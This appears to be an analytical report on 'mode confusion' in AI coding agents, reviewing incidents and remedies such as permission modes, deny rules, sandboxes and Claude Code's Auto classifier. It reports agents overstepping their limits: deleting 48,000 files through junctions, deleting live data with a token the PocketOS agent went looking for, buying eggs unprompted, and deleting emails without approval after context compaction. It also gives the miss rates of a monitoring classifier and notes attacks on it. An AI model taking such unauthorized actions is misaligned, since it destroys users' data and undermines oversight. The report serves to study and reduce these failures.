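SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that a developer asked an AI agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but the agent deleted the developer's working files while rebuilding a testing environment. The environment's folders contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere. Deleting a junction itself leaves the linked folder alone, but the agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them, and deleted the files it found.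 It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the record of past versions was unrecoverable.

Here the agent was wrong about its reach, and nothing suggests that anyone was wrong about the mode. The agent could delete files and had a good reason to delete some while rebuilding a test environment, but it was wrong about where those files were. The developer's belief isn't recorded in detail, but "This can't be real" suggests that they didn't expect the live files to be at risk.

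Knowing the permission mode would probably not have helped. Even if the session had been in Manual and the developer had read every prompt, a request to clear out the test folder would have looked like part of the job, and they might well have approved it. To refuse, they would have had to remember the junctions and realize that this command would follow them.

In both this incident and the PocketOS deletion, a command meant for a test environment hit live data. The PocketOS deletion involved the scope of a token, which is one of the layers that set an agent's powers, and changing it changes what the agent can do everywhere. A junction is a feature of the files the agent is working on, so even a complete and accurate display of Claude Code's settings would have shown the developer nothing unusual.

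### The wider record

Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents, the largest available, gives some sense of what people report, but neither it nor single cases can show how often such mistakes happen. Its 695 incidents come from two public repositories as they stood on June 17, 2026, and include the cases at Amazon, Replit, PocketOS and Meta but not the later ones. In 261 of the 695 (37.6 percent), the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. In 38 (5.5 percent), users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. An incident can count toward both figures.

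Not all of the 261 incidents are cases of mode confusion. In one, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, and no setting was involved. While developing their categories, the researchers had a group for incidents in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. That is very close to mode confusion, but they merged the group into the larger category, so there is no separate count of these incidents.

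Some lesser-known incidents are better examples of mode confusion than the famous ones. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues point out that the same request would have returned a list of options if the agent had only been able to report. These two configurations are different modes by definition, because the same words have different effects in them. The journalist may have known that Operator could buy things but expected it to ask first, in which case he was wrong only about its need for approval.

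In another case, Meta's AI app posted people's conversations in a public feed. Some people revealed medical and legal problems without fully realizing that others could read what they wrote. They were mistaken about where their messages would go, much as the agent Ash was when it mentioned a secret in a public channel.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is in use. The record probably overrepresents severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. Failures that a company catches internally or that nobody notices rarely appear in it. This especially affects mode confusion, because an operator can be wrong about the mode for weeks without any harm that a reporter would cover.

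The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 repository entries that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of the eligible incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the study's categories of failure are probably more reliable than its totals.

The repositories also lack much of the information needed to answer the four questions. They don't record how autonomously the agent was running, whether there was a checkpoint before the harmful action, how many actions separated it from the last human input, or whether anyone could undo it. Wang and colleagues recommend adding these details, but their list omits the surface and what the operator believed at the time. Without those two details, even a much larger collection could not show how many incidents began when someone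 moved from one surface to another.

### How well the incidents fit

| Incident | Who was probably mistaken, and about what | Fit with mode confusion | Role of surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The founder and the model, about what a token could do | Good for reach, unknown for review | Railway's dashboard allowed an undo, but its programming interface didn't. |
| Kiro at AWS | The engineer or AWS, about the permissions of a role | Partial | Kiro's documented defaults differ, but the engineer's surface is unknown. |
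| Replit | Perhaps the founder, about whether anything enforced the freeze | Partial at best, since the model seems to have ignored an instruction | None known |
| OpenClaw inbox | The director, about whether deletions would wait for her | Good if the instruction was lost, otherwise poor | She couldn't stop the agent from her phone. |
| 48,000 files | The model, about where a folder led | None | None known |

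The incidents that fit well do so only if "mode" is read broadly. At PocketOS, the same deletion request would have failed with a token limited to domains and succeeded with the one the agent found, so the token's scope meets the definition. But nobody there misread a mode label or forgot a setting. If "mode" means only the permission mode, none of the five incidents is a clear case. The closest is the OpenClaw inbox, where a sentence served as the permission mode.

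None of the five incidents is known to have happened because an agent had different powers on two of its surfaces. The OpenClaw case comes nearest, but there the phone limited what the director could do, while the agent's own powers stayed the same. There are at least three possible reasons why no such incident is known. Such confusion may be rare. It may be common but do little harm, as in the opening example, where the developer can undo the unplanned renaming of a field. Or it may sometimes cause serious harm that people record as "user error" or "the AI deleted my files" because nobody noted which window the person was typing in.

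## Which remedies work, and on what evidence

After their incidents, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access, and Railway added a delay to deletions made through its API. Both changes protect data even when the operator and the model are wrong about the agent's powers. Other remedies are meant to correct that mistaken belief, most obviously by showing people the mode more clearly.

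### Making the mode harder to miss

A clearer display could help an operator who thinks a session is in Plan when it is in Auto. In *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback* (1992), Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton tested two ways of making a mode noticeable. They had 12 experts and 12 novices add words to a document in a simplified version of vi, a text editor notorious for confusion between its insert and command modes.

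Each person worked under four conditions. They switched modes either with keys or by holding down a piano's sustain pedal while they typed text, and the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in insert mode. Every few seconds they had to respond to a beep by clicking on a number on a second computer, which gave them many chances to forget the mode.

The pedal and the pink screen both significantly reduced mode errors, but the pedal helped more. It explained 11.0 to 15.6 percent of the variation in error counts, compared with 4.1 to 4.8 percent for the screen color. The ranges depend on whether an unnecessary press of the Escape key counts as an error. The pedal also helped people get back to editing faster after an interruption, but the pink screen did not.

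In a second experiment, 15 experts also tried a pedal that switched modes with each press, so they didn't have to hold it down. They made fewer errors with the held pedal than with this pedal or the keyboard. By the stricter count, the switching pedal was no better than the keyboard. So the benefit came from having to hold the pedal down, and using a foot was not enough.

These results fit the finding that pilots often miss mode displays. People can ignore any visual signal, even a whole pink screen, and an agent's mode label is much smaller. Sound may be harder to ignore. Sellen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Monk in which giving each mode its own key sound cut mode errors by a third.

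The experts also habitually pressed Escape an extra time to make sure they had left insert mode, which is harmless in vi. Claude Code has no equivalent, because an extra press of Shift+Tab switches the session to another mode.

An agent may work for hours, and nobody can hold down a pedal that long. But an operator could hold a key while a short batch of risky commands runs, or a harness could end bypassPermissions after a few minutes unless the operator renews it. Renewal is a weaker reminder, since the operator feels nothing between renewals. Both ideas are untested with agents. A simpler change would put a warning, such as "Edits will run without review", beside the button that sends a request. A warning in the approval prompt would not help someone who wrongly expects a prompt, because none would appear.

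### One record for the screen and the model

In the Cursor mismatch, the screen was right but the model had the wrong mode, so a better label would not have fixed it. The harness could prevent this by keeping a single record of the session's mode and limits, and generating both the screen label and the model's instructions from it. The code that allows or blocks actions would read the same record.

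Suppose the record is at version 4 when the operator switches from read-only to editing. The record becomes version 5, the label changes, and the model's next input includes a new notice. If the model had already requested an action based on version 4, the harness could send back the new notice and let the model decide again.

Claude Code already works partly like this. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool also hides that tool from the model. Anthropic also says that if the operator switches modes while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards any verdict it wouldn't have requested in the new mode.

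A list of tools is a poor record of an agent's powers. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 tasks in Claude Code without its file-editing tools. It edited files through the shell instead, and the number of tasks it passed was within one of the number in its normal runs. A record that listed no editing tools would have been accurate but would have misled almost anyone. The record should therefore list effects, such as "can change files in this folder".

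The evidence for a shared record is indirect. It would rule out the kind of mismatch that Cursor had, but nobody has compared agents with and without it. If the record is wrong, the operator and the model will have the same wrong information, so no disagreement between them will warn the operator. This is a smaller problem if the harness enforces limits from the same record, because then the record can hardly be wrong about the review step. It could still be wrong about reach, for instance about what a token gives access to.

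Some users have the agent begin every reply with a label, such as "Discussion" when it is only talking and "Build" when it is changing something. If files change during a reply labeled "Discussion", the user knows that something is wrong. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the label shows only the model's own classification of what it is doing and doesn't restrict it. Users can also add the current mode to the end of each prompt, which can correct the model if the user has the mode right.

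### Fewer modes, or modes that suit the place

Reducing the number of modes leaves users fewer to confuse. Sellen and colleagues mention the computer scientist Tesler, who argued in 1981 for eliminating modes altogether. They reply that almost everything people do involves modes, and that "modeless" systems are usually ones whose modes are easy to see and leave. This applies to agents too, because even if a vendor made its agent ask before every action on every surface, the agent would still have access to different things on a laptop and in the cloud.

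Consistency may matter more than the number of modes. An operator has six things to learn if six modes mean the same thing on four surfaces, but 24 if each mode differs on each surface. Leveson lists inconsistent behavior among the features that led to mode confusion in aircraft, which is some evidence, but I know of no experiment on it with agents.

There are also good reasons for permissions to differ between surfaces. A disposable cloud machine with a copy of the code and a credential for one branch can safely run commands that would be reckless on a laptop logged in to live systems. Identical rules would either add needless approval prompts in the cloud or remove useful ones on the laptop. Claude Code therefore ties some permissions to the environment. Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, and on Linux and macOS the program won't start in that mode with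 full administrator rights unless it detects a recognized sandbox.

The two positions are compatible if surfaces offer different modes but never use one name for two sets of rules. "Accept edits" in a Claude Code cloud session could be renamed "Edit and push to a branch", which is what it does. It would also help if mode names stated separately when the agent must ask and what it can reach. A University of Texas at Austin lecture on agent permissions divides the subject into "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" and recommends setting each deliberately. An operator who sees "never asks, disposable machine" on one surface and "never asks, your laptop" on another has much less to remember.

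Moving a task calls for more caution, because the operator may assume the agent has the same powers as on the old surface. When a session moves from the cloud to a laptop, the harness could start it in Manual and list what has changed, such as access to the laptop's files and logins. Users might click through the list without reading it, but that is less likely with one notice per move than with one per command, and anyone who ignores the notice is still in Manual. Starting in Manual can stall work, however. Claude Code starts some background sessions in Manual if it can't find a record that the user accepted the warning about bypassPermissions, and a user who expected the work to run overnight may find it stalled in the morning.

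### Limits the harness enforces

A deny rule protects people even if the operator wrongly thinks the session is in Plan or the model wrongly treats a command as approved, because Claude Code's check doesn't depend on either assumption. When the model requests a command, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic notes that a broad deny rule also overrides a narrower allow rule, so a permission somebody saved months ago can't make an exception to it.

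A limit typed into the conversation can fail at more points, because the text has to stay in the model's context and the model has to recognize that it applies to the next action and comply. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test of whether such a limit stays in context. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The test used 20 random seeds and five ways of telling the agent to carry on, such as "continue".

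The agent deleted no emails without approval before the harness condensed the conversation. Afterward, it did so in 30 percent of sessions. When the user repeated the instruction right after the harness condensed the conversation, it did so in 13 percent.

In *The Missing Boundary*, agents never exceeded their limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87 percent of cases when the summary left them out. The two studies suggest that a good summary prevents most of these failures. They differ on whether having the limit in view is always enough, which may be because they used different models and tasks. An operator can't tell from the outside whether a limit stated in conversation is still in force.

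The limits on an agent can all feel alike to its operator. Yan, in the study of 30 incidents, notes that a boundary may be a rule the model reads, a sandbox, or a habit the operator has picked up from watching the agent. Only the sandbox still restricts the agent when the model misreads the situation. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token when it changed its plan.

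Deny rules still match only the wording of a command, and Anthropic says that such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program. Opus 5 edited files through the shell without trying to get around anything, but a developer who had removed the editing tools to protect those files would have been wrong to think the agent couldn't change them. A user-installed add-on can also approve some calls that a deny rule would block.

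Anthropic's answer is to add a sandbox, because the operating system then limits file and network access no matter how the agent words its command. At PocketOS, a sandbox that couldn't connect to Railway would have stopped the deletion regardless of what anyone believed about the token. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and people who tire of doing this may turn the sandbox off.

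### Review by a second model

Auto mode is meant to catch dangerous actions without relying on the operator's attention. It can also catch some of the model's false beliefs. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the dangers it targets, such as when an agent thinks a shared resource is only for testing.

The review has two layers. One scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The other is the classifier, which checks what the agent is about to do. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased toward blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer alternative.

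Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and says so, that claim won't affect the classifier's decision. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, so it may lack the evidence that the database is live.

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the mode:

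| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

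Later figures look better. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while Anthropic reports that Auto blocked 89 percent of them. Auto blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Auto's classifier, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an outside stress test, gives a miss rate of 81 percent on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

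Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in Auto. But people choose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions. I would give more weight to the results from the testers, who at least faced the same commands as the classifier.

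Auto is probably better than an operator who clicks through prompts, though Anthropic says it may be worse than one who reads each prompt carefully. Operators still need to know which mode they are in. Edits in the working directory skip the classifier, so the operator has to know that nobody checks them. Someone who thinks they are in Auto but is in bypassPermissions has no classifier.

Auto also gives operators more to keep track of. It pauses after repeated blocks, and it can deny an action because Anthropic's server returned no verdict. In the original design, a scripted run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now it continues without the blocked action, so an operator who remembers the old behavior might take a finished run as proof that nothing was blocked.

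Operators who want a person to approve certain actions can set an ask rule, which still forces a prompt in Auto. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rules that users write

People might know an agent's limits better if they set them themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

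The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
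|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

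The rules themselves did little harm, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of them without blocking any legitimate action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

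Yan's data can't establish why people with rules approved more. The participants most opposed to an action may have blocked it in advance, so that only those who minded less saw the prompts. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead in this group overall. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that a request reaching them had already passed some test.

These results call for caution because nothing real was at stake and the session took about 11 minutes. Some of the "overreach" was also arguably welcome, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the original sample gave a similar result. The experiment's automated review sent doubtful actions to a person and never blocked them itself, so it isn't a test of Claude Code's Auto.

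Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so vendors can't use that feeling to measure protection. Yan suggests showing people examples of actions that would trigger a prompt, and an estimate of how often they would see one, before they choose a rule. Narrower rules, such as "allow messages to this person", could also help.

Plain-language rules can also create false beliefs. A user who chooses "never delete" will expect the agent never to delete anything, but software has to decide which tools count as "deleting", and it can get this wrong. Yan built a classifier to make these decisions and tested it with a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action. It failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. The test set was deliberately hard, and the participants' rules didn't depend on this classifier.

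### Learning when to ask

If people choose "ask" because they can't predict what they will want, the agent could learn their preferences from their decisions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. It separates hard limits, such as "never write to this folder", from softer preferences, and the program enforces the hard limits without relying on the agent's model. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones. High-scoring actions run silently, those in the middle run but appear in a summary, and low-scoring ones wait for the developer.

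In a small comparison, Hedwig and Claude Code each made 11 changes for an imaginary cautious developer, and a judge model decided that four of them needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two that didn't need one. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four and none of the others. For an imaginary permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never asked.

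This is more a demonstration than a test, because each condition was run only once, there were no real users, and Hedwig started with 60 simulated decisions to learn from. The count also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would have appeared regardless of the instructions. Still, the demonstration illustrates that a written instruction to ask first is less reliable than a check by the program.

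I worry more that Hedwig's rules change over time. After enough approvals, an action that used to prompt runs silently, without the developer having asked for the change. This is a slow, indirect mode change. And if people approve more than 90 percent of prompts partly out of habit, Hedwig may learn that habit and treat it as trust. Shukla and colleagues do provide some protection. Developers can inspect the learned preferences and withdraw trust from one area of the code, and Hedwig shows its interpretation of each new rule before saving it. A user study would have to test whether developers would look often enough.

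### A test across surfaces

Most of these remedies lack direct evidence because nobody has measured the confusion they are supposed to reduce. Michael and Roesner came closest to a suitable test when they tried out chatbots, desktop agents and a browser agent, but they examined these systems only from the outside and didn't ask users or models to predict what would happen.

A vendor could run a fuller version:

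1. Write a fixed set of requests, such as renaming a field, deleting a folder, pushing a change, reading a password file and contacting an outside website.
2. Set up the same project on every surface, with disposable accounts and decoy data. Include fresh sessions and ones that have just changed mode or moved from another surface.
3. Ask people who use the product whether each action will take effect, whether anyone will check it first, and what it could affect. Put the same questions to the model in a separate copy of the session, so that the questions don't influence the run.
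4. Send the requests, and check the decoys to see what changed. Do not rely on the agent's report or its list of tools.
5. Have a script send the same actions straight to the harness, because a model may decline something that the harness would allow.
6. Compare the predictions with the results for each surface, and start with the cases where people expected a review and there wasn't one.

Testing eight requests on five surfaces, both in a fresh session and after a move from another surface, gives 80 cases. If 40 people each predict 20 of them, every case gets ten predictions. That is enough to find a common misunderstanding but not to rule one out, because even if all ten predictions are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). With 100 correct predictions out of 100, that upper limit would fall to about 3 percent.

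People who know they are being tested will check the mode label more carefully than they do at work, so the test would probably underestimate confusion. Interrupting some participants during ordinary work, with the screen covered, would reduce this bias. A vendor might also be tempted to choose easy requests, which is a reason to publish the requests and let outsiders repeat the test.

The same setup could compare remedies. Half of the participants could see the old label and half a new one, or half of the model's sessions could get their notices from a shared record. The vendor would need to repeat the basic test whenever a default changes.
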